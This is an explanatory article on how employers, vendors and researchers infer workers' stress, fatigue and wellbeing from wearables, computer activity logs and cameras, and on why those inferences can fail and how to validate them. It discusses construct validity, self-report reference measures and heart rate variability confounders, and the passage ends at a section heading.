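# Inferring workers' stress, fatigue and wellbeing from sensor data: how the inferences go wrong and how to check them

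## What is inferred about workers from sensor data

Passive sensing means collecting data about people from devices or software without asking them anything. For example, a watch can log heart rate, and a program can count keystrokes. Employers, software vendors and researchers use such data to infer whether workers are stressed, tired, close to burnout, or well. Stress and wellbeing are constructs, which means they cannot be observed directly. They have to be inferred from proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for them. Hours online, for example, may be used as a proxy for overwork.

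Employers commonly monitor workers, but monitoring their bodies is rarer. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that digital systems automatically log the working hours of 37% of EU workers. Track cards record the entry, exit or movement of 36%, and cameras monitor the activities of 14%. In *OSH Pulse*, a 2025 poll of 25,688 people for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, 7% of workers said that digital technology monitored their heart rate, blood pressure, posture or the like. These figures count monitoring for any purpose, and an employer that logs door cards may never use them to infer stress.

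### The sensors

Wrist devices and smart rings measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting what is reflected. They use the pulse to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between heartbeats. HRV often falls under strain, but it also falls for other reasons. Many devices also record movement, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweat, and estimate sleep by combining several signals. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of people doing their ordinary jobs and found that most research on stress and anxiety relied on heart signals from the wrist.

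Phones also record location, movement and how much they are used. Satellite positioning works badly indoors, so researchers use Bluetooth beacons there. In one hospital study that Nepal and colleagues describe, staff carried tags and researchers placed receiving hubs in different rooms. The researchers assumed each person was in the room whose hub received the strongest signal, then looked for recurring patterns in the sequence of rooms each person visited.

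Monitoring software on office computers logs keyboard and mouse input and the application or website in use. *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also lists screenshots among the tools that employers use. E-mail and calendar systems record the times and participants of messages and meetings. Microsoft's Viva Insights uses these records to compute dozens of measures, such as the hours a person spends on e-mail outside working hours. In hospitals, the audit logs of electronic health records similarly record when a nurse charts, searches or enters an order.

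Cameras record the face and posture. *WELD* (2025) describes a dataset of workplace emotions inferred from facial expressions, which one organisation's existing security cameras recorded over several years. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) presents a research system that combines data from a camera and an eye tracker with computer activity and the worker's own reports. The worker can pause the sensors. In trucks, a dashboard camera can face the driver. The fleet-technology company Samsara looks for signs of drowsiness such as head nodding, yawning and face-rubbing (*Drowsiness detection*).

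### From a signal to an action

There are several steps between a sensor and any action that affects a worker. A device or program records a raw signal. Software condenses the signal into features, such as average heart rate over five minutes. A model, which may be a simple rule or a program trained on examples, turns the features into a score. A cut-off turns the score into a label such as "stressed", and a person or an automatic system acts on the label.

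ActivTrak, a US company that sells workforce analytics, documents the whole chain on its help pages. The raw signal is activity on the worker's computer. The feature is productive hours per day, which the software calculates by adding up the time spent in applications and sites that count as productive. The model compares those hours with a daily goal that the employer chooses. By default, ActivTrak's *Workload Balance* labels a person "overutilized" at 20% or more above the goal and "underutilized" at 20% or more below it. With a goal of seven hours, the cut-offs are 8 hours 24 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The company's annual report, ActivTrak (2026), also classes employees as at risk of burnout if they spend more than 75% of the year overutilized. A manager who sees the label can move work to others, hire, or drop a project.

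Learned models are trained on examples that include the answers. In another study covered by Nepal and colleagues' survey, 39 employees of a Japanese company wore wristbands for 30 days and rated their stress, mood and health from 0 to 100 every morning. The researchers then tried to forecast the next day's ratings from the previous day's body data. The ratings were the reference measure, which is what an inference is checked against. People in the field often call this "ground truth", but the term overstates the certainty of a self-rating.

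Commercial scores can involve several steps of inference. Oura, which makes a smart ring, offers a score called Cumulative Stress that combines a month of data on sleep continuity, the heart's response to stress, small movements in sleep, temperature regulation and the effect of activity, according to Endurance Sportswire. One of these inputs, the heart's response to stress, is already an interpretation of the heart signal.

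### One worker's day

Ines is a hypothetical claims assessor at an insurance company. She wears a sensor ring, her laptop runs activity-monitoring software, and her employer analyses e-mail times. A single system receives all of this data.

| Time | Reading | Label a system might give | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 4 hours 50 minutes of sleep | Fatigued | She took the ring off at 5:00 to charge it and slept until 7:00 |
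| 10:00 | Heart rate of 105 at her desk, against a usual 70 | Stressed | She was presenting a case she was proud of, and enjoying it |
| 14:00–15:30 | No typing or mouse movement | Disengaged | She was inspecting a customer's flooded kitchen and taking notes on paper |
| 21:30 | An e-mail to a colleague | Overworked | She had stopped at 16:00 to fetch her son and finished the task after his bedtime |

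The readings fail in different ways. The sleep figure is wrong. The heart rate is accurate and does show physiological arousal, meaning bodily activation whatever its cause, but arousal occurs with delight as well as dread. The laptop log correctly shows when the keyboard was used, but not when work was being done. ActivTrak by default starts counting a break after five minutes without computer activity, so on that log alone the kitchen visit looks like a very long break. The e-mail record is accurate and its label might even be true, but the timestamp would be the same whether Ines is glad of the arrangement or worn out by it.

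Each of these inferences lacks context, meaning the circumstances that explain a reading, such as the task, caring duties, illness or a working pattern. The innocent explanations may not be true either, and Ines could have dreaded the presentation. The labels can also be reasonable guesses about many people at once. *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* (Rana, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 57 research and development employees in which late-night and weekend e-mail were among the main predictors of burnout scores. Such a pattern can hold across a department and still be misleading about Ines on a particular day.

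The labels can also contradict one another. Suppose Ines's laptop logged 5 hours 20 minutes of productive time that day, and her other days looked the same. ActivTrak's default rule with a seven-hour goal would class her as underutilized, while a count of her evening e-mails would class her as overworked, so a manager could receive advice both to increase her workload and to reduce it.

ActivTrak's guide for managers suggests looking for context, such as whether a deadline required the extra hours, or whether a person with few hours was on vacation or still learning the job. On another page, *Spot Employee Burnout Risk with Workforce Analytics*, the company says it is very important to ask the employee whether the manager has misread the signs. ActivTrak thus treats the label as the start of a conversation, but a busy manager may not use it that way.

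### Activity, state and wellbeing

Three kinds of claim appear in this field, often in the same sentence. An activity claim is about what a worker did, for example that Ines sent an e-mail at 21:30. A state claim is about how she was at a given time, for example that she was stressed at 10:00. A wellbeing claim is about how well her life at work is going, which covers far more than one morning's stress. Researchers define wellbeing in several competing ways.

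Sensors measure activity most directly, but even the name of an activity measure can be misleading. Microsoft's "meeting hours" include meetings in a person's calendar that the person never joined online, so someone who ignores half of all invitations will still appear to spend those hours in meetings. A claim about activity can be settled by finding out what happened, whereas checking a claim about a worker's state usually requires asking the worker at the time. A single answer on a single day would not be enough to check a claim about wellbeing.

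ActivTrak treats measures of activity as measures of wellbeing without any such check. Its glossary defines utilization, which the company calculates from productive hours and a goal, as "a measure of employee engagement and well-being". The glossary also defines burnout in terms of hours. Rana and colleagues use the word as clinicians and psychologists do, for a work-related condition of emotional exhaustion, detachment and a reduced feeling of accomplishment. When ActivTrak reports that burnout risk fell 22% in its data, to 5% of employees, it means that fewer people exceeded their hours goal for most of the year. That may well be good news, but the calculation doesn't require employees to report how they feel.

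Because the employer chooses the goal, it can change the number of people counted as at risk without changing anyone's work. With a seven-hour goal and the default threshold, someone who averages 8 hours 40 minutes of productive time is classed as overutilized. If the employer raises the goal to seven and a half hours, the cut-off rises to nine hours and the same person is classed as "healthy".

It is easy to miss when a text moves from what was measured to how workers feel. In *Benchmark Your Workforce*, a guide for ActivTrak's customers, Altemus reports that 75% of employees fall in the healthy range, based on their hours, and concludes that most team members work "without feeling overworked or under-challenged".

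A Microsoft playbook for customers who use both Viva Glint and Viva Insights says that Glint, a survey tool, shows how people feel, and that Insights shows how they work. Microsoft's *Measure workplace patterns with Viva Insights* is less clear about this distinction. Its employee wellbeing framework has only two elements, balance and capacity, and it gives managers figures such as the percentage of employees who work after hours for more than three hours a week. Ines, who sends e-mails in the evening, could easily be among them.

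### Who uses these systems, and the case for them

Employers buy these devices for different reasons, and some offer them as a benefit. Oura sells its ring to employers as a wellbeing programme, with readings of stress, resilience and sleep, and lists Google, Accenture and Bank of America among the employers that trust it. Oura says employees keep complete control of their data, so an employer that pays for the rings need not see anyone's stress score.

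Others want to manage workloads. ActivTrak's dashboard lists overutilized and underutilized people by name, and the company recommends it for preventing burnout, planning headcount and redistributing work after layoffs. In Viva Insights, Microsoft instead groups the data shown to managers, removes identities and adds random variation so that managers can't see any individual's activity. A wrong inference about Ines would then be included in a team average, and her manager wouldn't see it under her name.

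Trucking firms monitor drivers for fatigue to prevent crashes. When Samsara's camera system detects drowsiness, it sounds an alert in the cab and sends a text or e-mail to safety managers, who can follow up with coaching or a change of route. Samsara justifies the system by stating that a fatigued driver is three times as likely to crash and that more than 17% of fatal crashes involve a drowsy driver (Welbourne, 2024, *Now available for Samsara customers globally*). This is the clearest case for using sensors instead of questionnaires, because a driver who is nodding off can't fill one in.

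In *The Tesserae Project*, Mattingly, Gregg and colleagues (2019) enrolled 757 information workers across the United States and tracked them for a year with smartwatches, a phone app, beacons and social media. They wanted to know how well such sensors can measure job performance, mood, personality and sleep.

Vendors and researchers argue for passive sensing mainly by pointing to the faults of surveys. A questionnaire about the past month depends on memory, and an annual survey cannot catch a bad week in time to help. Researchers can instead use momentary self-report, which asks people several times a day, in ordinary life, how they feel at that moment. But the questions interrupt people and may change what they report, and *WELD* notes that such studies rarely last longer than four weeks. Sensors can collect data for months without requiring workers to answer questions, though wearables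 must be kept charged.

Workers also under-report burnout because of stigma or fear of the consequences, as Rana and colleagues point out. In an earlier round of the EU-OSHA poll, in 2022, half of workers agreed that disclosing a mental health condition would harm their career. A worker who would never tick "exhausted" on the company's form might still get help if a change in working hours prompted a manager to ask.

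The other argument for monitoring is that it gives early warning. Altemus (2026), in *The workforce risk that doesn't show up in your engagement survey*, argues that unused capacity builds up unnoticed until it shows up as unexpected resignations or poor performance. ActivTrak adds that managers often have to justify requests for more staff or a later deadline, and that figures make this easier. A record of hours could be more useful to an overloaded team than another survey.

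These complaints about surveys are fair, but they don't show that sensors work. That is hard to show because most of the wellbeing studies that Nepal and colleagues reviewed used workers' own questionnaire answers as the reference measure. If workers hide their stress on the questionnaire, a model that uses their answers as training labels will be trained to classify them as calm.

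## Defining stress, fatigue and wellbeing, and choosing a measure to check against

Errors can arise before any data is collected, because whoever builds a stress detector has to decide which state "stress" refers to and what evidence would show that the detector had found it. Better sensors won't help if these decisions are vague. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after.

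### Several states called stress

Researchers in occupational health usually define stress as a reaction to harmful aspects of work. In *Wearable devices and ecological momentary assessment EMA in the workplace*, a plan for measuring stress among Italian office workers, Dell'Aversana, Herold and colleagues (2026) describe it as an emotional, cognitive, behavioural and physiological reaction, with high arousal and often a feeling of not coping. They attribute it to an imbalance between the demands of a job and the resources that help a person meet them. A pulse sensor measures only the physiological part of this reaction, not the demands or the resources.

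Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables*, trace the term "stress" to Hans Selye, who used it for the bodily reactions of laboratory animals to cold, injury and excessive exercise. Many researchers now study perceived stress instead, meaning how stressed people say they feel. According to Booth and colleagues, earlier studies found only a small-to-medium association between the two. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which bodily responses matched people's own ratings during a stressful event, but not before or after it. An accurate pulse reading at 16:00 could therefore disagree with an honest answer at 17:00 just because they were taken at different times.

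People also differ in what they emphasise when they report an emotion. Barrett, Quigley and colleagues tested how well people could detect their own heartbeats, and collected reports of their emotions over time. Those who were more sensitive to their heartbeats put more emphasis on feeling activated or deactivated. So when one worker says she is stressed, she may mainly mean that her heart is pounding, while her colleague may mean that he can't see how to finish by Friday. A watch's readings would probably match her reports better than his, even if it recorded both pulses perfectly.

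Booth and colleagues note that moderate stress may be good for wellbeing, whereas stress that persists day after day damages health. They also suggest that bodily signals can't distinguish stress from excitement, which would explain why information about what a person is doing sometimes improves predictions. Ines was certainly aroused during the presentation she enjoyed, and perhaps stressed in a motivating sense, but an employer who wanted to prevent harm would have no reason to step in.

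Acute stress comes and goes with an event, such as an angry phone call, while chronic stress lasts for weeks or months. Adding up acute episodes doesn't measure chronic stress. A paramedic may have several episodes in a shift and recover from each, while an office worker who fears redundancy may have few visible peaks but never fully relax. Software that compares workers with their own recent average can miss chronic stress, because an average taken over three bad months makes those months look normal. Oura's Cumulative Stress score uses a month of data, which is a suitable period for chronic stress, but that alone doesn't show that the score measures it.

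### Sleepiness, tiredness and exhaustion

"Fatigue" is used equally loosely, for sleepiness, tiredness and exhaustion. Sleepiness is a tendency to fall asleep, and sleep relieves it. A truck driver can be sleepy on an empty road at 03:00 without having done anything strenuous. Tiredness is a feeling of low energy, usually after effort, and rest or a change of task may relieve it. Ines can be tired after eight hours of claims work and still be unable to nap. Exhaustion outlasts ordinary rest, and its emotional form is part of burnout as Rana and colleagues use the term. A nurse can sleep eight hours a night for months and still wake up exhausted every morning.

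The driver should stop and sleep, Ines needs a break, and the nurse may need a lighter workload or more colleagues. A single fatigue score doesn't show a manager which of these would help.

Workers' own reports can be ambiguous too, because English speakers use "tired" to mean sleepy, low on energy or irritated, as in "tired of this". If a researcher trains a model on answers to "Are you tired?", the labels mix all three meanings. Researchers would do better to ask separately how hard it is to stay awake, how much energy the worker has, and whether a free weekend makes any difference.

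### What wellbeing includes

The UN's International Labour Organization defines workplace wellbeing as covering every aspect of working life, including the safety of the premises, workers' feelings about their jobs, the social climate and the way the employer organises the work. On this definition, a person's stress level is at most one part of wellbeing.

NIOSH (2021), the US government's research institute for workplace safety and health, also counts life outside work as part of wellbeing. With the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, it developed the Worker Well-Being Questionnaire (WellBQ). NIOSH's *Mission Possible* says the institute measures "worker" wellbeing and not just "workplace" wellbeing because it wants employers to address risks in all parts of a worker's life. The questionnaire is anonymous, has 68 questions and takes about 15 minutes, according to Safety+Health's *NIOSH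 questionnaire aimed at gauging, enhancing worker well-being*. Chang, who explained the project to AIHA (2022), a US association of workplace health specialists, compared wellbeing to the weather, which no single measurement can capture.

NIOSH divides worker wellbeing into five domains. The table sets each of them against what passive sensing could plausibly reach.

| Domain | What sensors or logs could reach | What they would miss |
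|---|---|---|
| Work evaluation and experience | Working hours, interruptions, pace of computer work | Sense of purpose, satisfaction with pay, control over one's own work |
| Workplace policies and culture | Use of leave and flexible hours | Whether the rules are fair, whether workers trust their supervisor |
| Workplace physical environment and safety climate | Noise, temperature, air quality, falls | Whether a worker dares to report a hazard |
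| Health status | Sleep time, resting heart rate, movement | Pain, low mood, most illnesses |
| Home, community and society | Commuting time, work in the evening | Money worries, caring duties, friendships |

The right-hand column contains much of what people complain about when they dislike a job. Other records can fill some of the gaps. For example, a payroll system contains Ines's salary, but not her rent or what she thinks of a colleague's pay. Anyone who merges the domains into one wellbeing score must also decide how much weight to give pay relative to purpose, which can't be determined from sensor data. Workers and managers may also find it hard to agree on the weights, since people interviewed for *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (2023) disagreed on what workplace wellbeing is.

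A proxy can be useful without directly measuring the thing it stands for. If people who find their work pointless reliably sleep worse, for example, sleep data could be evidence about workers' sense of purpose. To show this, a developer would have to ask workers about purpose and compare their answers with their sleep data. A developer who checks a "wellbeing" score only against a question about stress learns only how well the score tracks stress.

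### What common proxies leave out

Hours online are a popular proxy for overwork because every office computer can log them. They don't measure how hard the work was or whether the worker chose the hours. Six hours of abusive phone calls can wear a person down more than nine hours on an absorbing project. The count also misses work away from the screen, such as Ines's visit to the flooded kitchen. A long day online is still worth asking about, since very long hours leave less time for sleep whatever the person thinks of the job.

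Whether an e-mail counts as after-hours depends on the sender's working hours. Ines was making up for an early finish, and a colleague in Singapore may be writing mid-morning her time. The log can also miss the most harmful evenings. A worker who lies awake until 02:00 worrying about a disciplinary meeting may send no e-mail, and the log would then wrongly suggest she had a restful evening.

It isn't clear whether more meetings or fewer are a bad sign. Eight hours of meetings a week may interrupt a programmer's work but be a core part of a manager's job. For a new employee who works from home, a full calendar can mean that colleagues are helping her, and a sudden drop in invitations can mean that they have started to leave her out. Meeting counts also leave out what was said, such as an argument between the worker and her boss.

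Step counts have a similar problem. A walk at lunchtime may well do an office worker good, and employers' wellness programmes often reward it. But a warehouse picker who walks 20,000 steps a day because the job requires it may have sore feet and no energy for exercise in the evening. A low count may mean that someone is unwell, uses a wheelchair, or left their phone in a drawer.

Researchers can test any such proxy before collecting data by trying to imagine one worker who has the state without the proxy and another who has the proxy without the state. If both are easy to imagine among the people the system will judge, the proxy needs to be combined with other information. Such examples don't prove that the proxy is useless, since late e-mail did help predict burnout scores in the study that Rana and colleagues cite. But they show which workers a validation study should include. A study of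 office staff who all work from nine to five could make after-hours e-mail look like a much better proxy than it would be at a company with many part-time parents.

### How wellbeing turns into productivity

Employers often buy wellbeing tools partly because they hope to improve job performance. Researchers often study wellbeing and performance together, and there is nothing wrong with doing so. Nepal and colleagues list monitoring workers' physiology, promoting safety and improving efficiency as uses of passive sensing at work. *Affect detection from wearables in the wild* describes a project that measured mental health and wellbeing along with job performance.

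Problems start when an employer treats productivity as a measure of wellbeing, which can happen gradually. An employer says that it wants healthy staff because healthy staff work well. Software can log work far more easily than health, so the dashboard mostly shows focus time and completed tasks. When those figures rise, the employer concludes that the wellbeing programme has succeeded, although nobody has asked the staff how they are. ActivTrak's definition of utilization substitutes productivity for wellbeing completely.

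Productivity and wellbeing can easily diverge. Dell'Aversana and colleagues mention presenteeism, or working while unwell. A worker who spends eight hours at the computer with a fever may look the same in an activity log as a healthy one. They also warn that records of absence and performance may not fully reflect the psychological risks of a job, because other things affect those records too. Someone who fears dismissal may produce more for months, while someone who starts leaving at 16:00 to see his children may produce a little less and be much better off. To check whether a system measures wellbeing or only output, a buyer can ask the vendor which figures would change if everyone became happier and output stayed the same.

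### Choosing a reference measure

Researchers commonly check a proxy against people's own answers, according to *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild* (2021). *Affect detection from wearables in the wild* describes a project in which all the reference measures of stress, anxiety and mood came from validated questionnaires. The researchers measured each both as a stable trait, once at the start, and as a state that varies. The distinction matters because knowing that Ines is generally anxious doesn't tell you how she felt at 10:00 on Tuesday.

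Momentary self-report is the most direct check on a claim about a particular time, such as 10:00 on Tuesday, because the worker answers then and relies little on memory. Its main weakness is the burden on participants. In one research protocol for studying stress at work, they answered questions every 90 minutes for 15 days. Dell'Aversana and colleagues report that in an Australian trial of this protocol only 49.1% completed the questionnaire. The gaps are unlikely to be random, because a worker in the middle of a crisis ignores her phone, so a study can easily miss the stressful moments it was designed to record. To reduce the burden, researchers often ask only one question about each state, but a single answer contains more random error than an average over ten questions.

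Longer questionnaires reduce that error. The widely used Perceived Stress Scale asks how often in the past month a person felt nervous, overwhelmed or out of control. Booth and colleagues consider such scales appropriate reference measures because researchers have tested their construct validity. But a bad morning may affect a person's answers about the whole month. Dell'Aversana and colleagues also point to negative affectivity, a tendency to see things in a bad light, which can lower a person's ratings of both the job and their own wellbeing. A monthly scale suits claims about chronic stress. If a researcher attaches one monthly score to 30 days of watch data, all 30 rows share the same score, and a model trained on them may learn to recognise stressed people but not stressful days.

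Cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress, can be measured without asking anyone to describe a feeling. Booth and colleagues call it a reliable proxy for physiological stress in laboratory studies, but it is less convenient to use at work. Each test takes one to five minutes, so frequent tests disturb the ordinary day that the researcher wants to observe. Cortisol also rises around waking and falls over the day, and in saliva it peaks some 20 minutes after a stressful event, so a sample is hard to interpret without an accurate record of when it was taken. Dell'Aversana and colleagues add that a single biological marker can hardly isolate stress caused by work. Even a perfect cortisol test would be a reference only for the body's response, because it could not show whether a worker felt overwhelmed.

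Supervisor ratings cost little, and a good supervisor who has known someone for years may notice a change before the person admits it. But supervisors mostly see behaviour and results, so they can easily end up rating someone's work instead of their wellbeing. Some supervisors also cause the stress they are asked to rate. If a system's scores agree with supervisors' ratings, the system may have learned only to reproduce impressions the employer already had.

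Self-reported measures depend on what workers are willing to admit. Booth and colleagues cite a 2006 poll of American employees in which only about 40% of highly stressed workers felt comfortable mentioning it to their employers. If the employer can see the answers, the rest have a reason to hide their stress. The effect on a validation study depends on who hides it. If everyone reports two points less than they feel, the ordering of workers stays the same, and only the average and the cut-offs are wrong. If only the most stressed workers hide it by reporting a middling number, the ordering is wrong too, and a sensor that correctly identified them would appear to be mistaken.

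Anonymity helps with an ordinary survey such as the WellBQ, but a sensor study can't rely on it completely, because someone has to match each worker's answers to that worker's sensor data. An outside research team can hold the key linking the two and give the employer nothing about individuals, but workers must also believe that it will. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless the study reports who could see the answers and what workers knew about that access.

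Because none of these measures is sufficient, Dell'Aversana and colleagues recommend comparing different kinds of evidence (triangulation), such as questionnaires, interviews and heart data, before concluding that a hazard exists. The conclusion is stronger if the sources agree. Sources that disagree may be measuring different things.

### The semantic gap

Das Swain, Chen and colleagues investigated such disagreement in *Semantic Gap in Predicting Mental Wellbeing through Passive Sensing* (2022). They used passive data from sensors and social media to predict both people's own reports of stress and anxiety and their high arousal duration, a bodily measure of how long a person spent in a state of strong activation. They then compared which features of the data best predicted each reference measure.

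The best predictors depended on the reference measure. Features with psychological content, such as the language people used, better predicted what people reported, while behavioural features, such as sleep, better predicted arousal. Combining both kinds improved the predictions for either measure. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) cites the study as evidence of the limits of self-report as ground truth, but the result is equally evidence of the limits of arousal. A vendor could truthfully say that its system predicts stress well, meaning arousal, while the customer thinks it shows how workers feel.

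Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, measured the gap more directly. They gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for 85 days and asked them four times a day to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch calculated its own stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, HRV and activity. They averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each answer and examined whether each student's averages rose and fell with their ratings.

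The watch's stress scores hardly tracked the students' own reports. In the 730 students with enough data, the watch's score was 0.49 points higher for each extra point on the questionnaire. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would thus correspond to a rise of about three points out of 100. An increase of one standard deviation in reported stress went with an increase of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch's score. The relationship also varied between students. If it follows a normal distribution, as the researchers assumed in their model, it was negative for roughly a third of them, meaning that the watch tended to show less stress when they reported more.

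To check whether they had compared the wrong minutes, Siepe and colleagues tried periods from 15 minutes to four hours, before, around or after each answer. The increase in the watch's stress score per questionnaire point stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. The score varied much more with the time of day than with the students' feelings, and was lowest in the morning and considerably higher later on. The model's average effects explained about 13% of the variation in the score when the time of day was included, but only 0.1% when it was left out. An analysis that reported only the 13% could therefore suggest that the watch tracks students' feelings, when most of that figure comes from the time of day.

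Garmin's data matched reported tiredness slightly better than reported stress. Its "body battery" score is supposed to show how much energy the body has left, though Siepe and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed validation of it. The score fell by 1.55 points out of 100 for each extra point of reported tiredness, or 0.082 standard deviations for each standard deviation of tiredness. Measures of sleep agreed much more clearly, which makes sense because sleep is a narrower concept than stress.

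The participants were young, about 80% of them were women, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. Most reported little stress, with an average of 2.43 on the seven-point scale, and agreement might be better among people who have very bad days. Workers could also differ from students in other ways. But the study was large, followed people in ordinary life, and tested a commercial stress score of the kind a workplace programme might use.

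### Whether self-report is to blame

Developers of sensing systems can reasonably respond to results like these by pointing out that self-reports contain random error. People tap the wrong number, interpret the question differently from day to day, or answer without thinking, so even an excellent sensor would agree poorly with their answers.

Statisticians can calculate how much. Suppose that every measurement consists of a true value plus random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the true values, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise at all. Random errors in two separate measures don't rise and fall together, so they add nothing to the covariance between the measures. They do increase the spread of each one. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so the errors make it smaller:

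observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If perceived stress and some bodily state have a true correlation of 0.30, and the self-report has a reliability of 0.6 and the sensor 0.7, the researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.19. This is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.6 × 0.7, which is about 0.65. Even a perfect relationship would therefore appear as a correlation of only about 0.65. It is unfair to demand that a sensor match self-reports almost perfectly, and a study that found a correlation of 0.6 with such measures would be close to the maximum.

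The correction is less helpful to someone who has to use the score. Correcting for both sources of error gives 0.30, the correlation expected with a perfect questionnaire and a perfect sensor, but a manager has to use the real, noisy sensor. The relevant figure for the manager corrects only for error in the self-report. It is 0.19 divided by the square root of 0.6, or about 0.25. The sensor's score would then account for about 6% of the variation in how stressed people really feel, compared with the 4% that the study seemed to show.

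The result also depends heavily on the reliabilities used in the formula. If both measures have a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.19 becomes a "true" correlation of 0.63. A vendor that corrects its results this way should explain how it estimated the reliabilities and also publish the uncorrected figure.

Random error also can't easily explain the result of Siepe and colleagues. Their standardised figure of 0.026 is not exactly a correlation, but if we treat it as one, reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 would imply a true correlation of roughly 0.04. For the true correlation to be 0.30, both measures would need reliabilities of about 0.09, meaning that more than 90% of the variation in each was noise. The same students also used the same phones and watches to report and record their sleep, and those reports agreed robustly with the recordings, which general carelessness should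 have prevented.

Averaging provides another test, because random errors cancel out over many answers. Siepe and colleagues also compared each student's average reported stress over the whole period with their average watch score. A student who reported one point more stress on average had a watch score only 0.56 points higher, and the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference at all. If random errors in the answers were the main problem, the averages should have agreed much better than the individual answers and scores did. The test isn't decisive, though, because averaging doesn't remove lasting differences in how people use a scale.

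The formula also doesn't account for errors that aren't random. Reliability only means that a measure gives consistent results. If stressed workers hide their stress from an employer, their answers can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. A watch's stress readings can be just as consistent even if they also respond to coffee.

If a developer decides that workers' answers are too poor to use, the sensor has no reference measure, and its scores are no more credible than before. The developer can check a claim about arousal against a medical-grade heart monitor or a cortisol test. But checking a claim about how stressed workers feel still requires asking them, and the developer can get better answers by asking clearer questions, collecting more responses and making sure the employer isn't watching.

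## What body, keyboard and face signals can show about a person's state

A sensor can detect stress only through its physical effects. Stress can change the timing of the heartbeat, the sweat on the skin, the way a person types and the muscles of the face. Climbing stairs, strong coffee, a fever or good news can change them too, and the reading may look the same whatever the cause.

### How stress changes the heartbeat

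The autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious effort, controls the heart through two branches. The sympathetic branch speeds the heart up to prepare the body for effort or danger. The parasympathetic branch, which acts mainly through the vagus nerve, slows it down and dominates at rest. Under acute stress, the parasympathetic branch becomes less active and the sympathetic branch more active, so the heart beats faster.

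The branches also work at different speeds. The vagus nerve can change the heart's timing from one beat to the next, while sympathetic effects build up more slowly and last longer (Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context*). Differences between neighbouring beats therefore mostly reflect vagal activity. At rest, the heart speeds up a little with each breath in and slows down with each breath out, but this variation shrinks under stress.

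A common measure of the variation is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* gives a formula for N intervals between heartbeats, RR₁ to RR_N, that amounts to this:

RMSSD = √{ [(RR₂ − RR₁)² + (RR₃ − RR₂)² + … + (RR_N − RR_N₋₁)²] / (N − 1) }

Suppose a chest strap records five intervals between heartbeats of 800, 820, 790, 830 and 810 milliseconds. The successive differences are 20, −30, 40 and −20. Their squares are 400, 900, 1,600 and 400, which average 825, and the square root of 825 gives an RMSSD of about 28.7 milliseconds. The average interval is 810 milliseconds, a heart rate of 74 beats a minute. If every interval had lasted exactly 810 milliseconds, the heart rate would still be 74 but the RMSSD would be zero.

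Five intervals cover about four seconds, which is too short for real use. The standard recording lasts five minutes, although Ghazzal and colleagues report that one or two minutes, and sometimes 30 seconds, give similar results in people at rest. They also cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies which found that HRV reflects both acute and chronic psychological stress, so developers have a sound reason to use it.

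Researchers have long used the ratio of slow to fast variations in heart rate, the LF:HF ratio, to measure the balance between sympathetic and parasympathetic activity. Ghazzal and colleagues advise against this. The slow variations depend partly on the vagus nerve and on reflexes that regulate blood pressure, so they don't measure sympathetic activity alone. A change in the ratio could come from more parasympathetic activity, less sympathetic activity or both. A product that describes its stress score as "autonomic balance" may rely on this older interpretation.

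### Other causes of the same heart reading

Different bodily states can produce the same HRV value. The table lists some causes that a workplace system could easily mistake for stress or for calm. Most of the effects listed are from the review by Ghazzal and colleagues.

| Cause | Effect on the heart signal | Possible mistake at work |
|---|---|---|
| Exertion | RMSSD can fall below 5 milliseconds during moderately hard exercise, and HRV may take hours to recover after a hard session | A lunchtime run looks like a stressful afternoon |
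| Standing up | Heart rate usually rises | A worker who raises an adjustable desk seems to become tense |
| A large meal | HRV can fall for a few hours, depending on the food | Everyone seems more stressed after lunch |
| Alcohol | HRV falls within about an hour and can stay low through the night | A birthday dinner looks like poor recovery from work |
| Caffeine | HRV falls in some occasional users, often stays the same in regular ones, and rises in some studies | No fixed correction for coffee would suit everybody |
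| Tobacco | HRV falls within minutes | A cigarette break looks more stressful than the work |
| Heat and dehydration | HRV can fall, especially after exercise in the heat | A cook seems more stressed in July |
| Short sleep | Heart rate rises, and HRV takes several nights to recover | The system blames the job for a new baby |
| Illness or medication | A fever speeds up the heart, while beta-blockers slow it down | A worker on beta-blockers looks calm during a crisis |

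Some of these causes can themselves result from stress. A worker who is dreading a disciplinary hearing may sleep badly and drink more. A system that detected the effects of the alcohol would be right to flag her as stressed, but it would also flag a colleague who had been drinking at a wedding.

Regular exercise in a person's free time tends to raise HRV over the long term, but Ghazzal and colleagues cite research that associates prolonged, intense physical work with lower HRV at night. An employer that compared warehouse pickers with office staff could therefore mistake a difference in physical load for a difference in stress.

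Developers can remove some of these influences by comparing each person's readings with their own usual ones. Age, long-term fitness and a daily dose of the same medicine then matter much less. Ghazzal and colleagues recommend wrist devices for following relative changes in one person at rest or asleep. But a personal baseline can't remove the effects of things that change from day to day, such as a cold or a missed lunch.

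### Telling stress from housework

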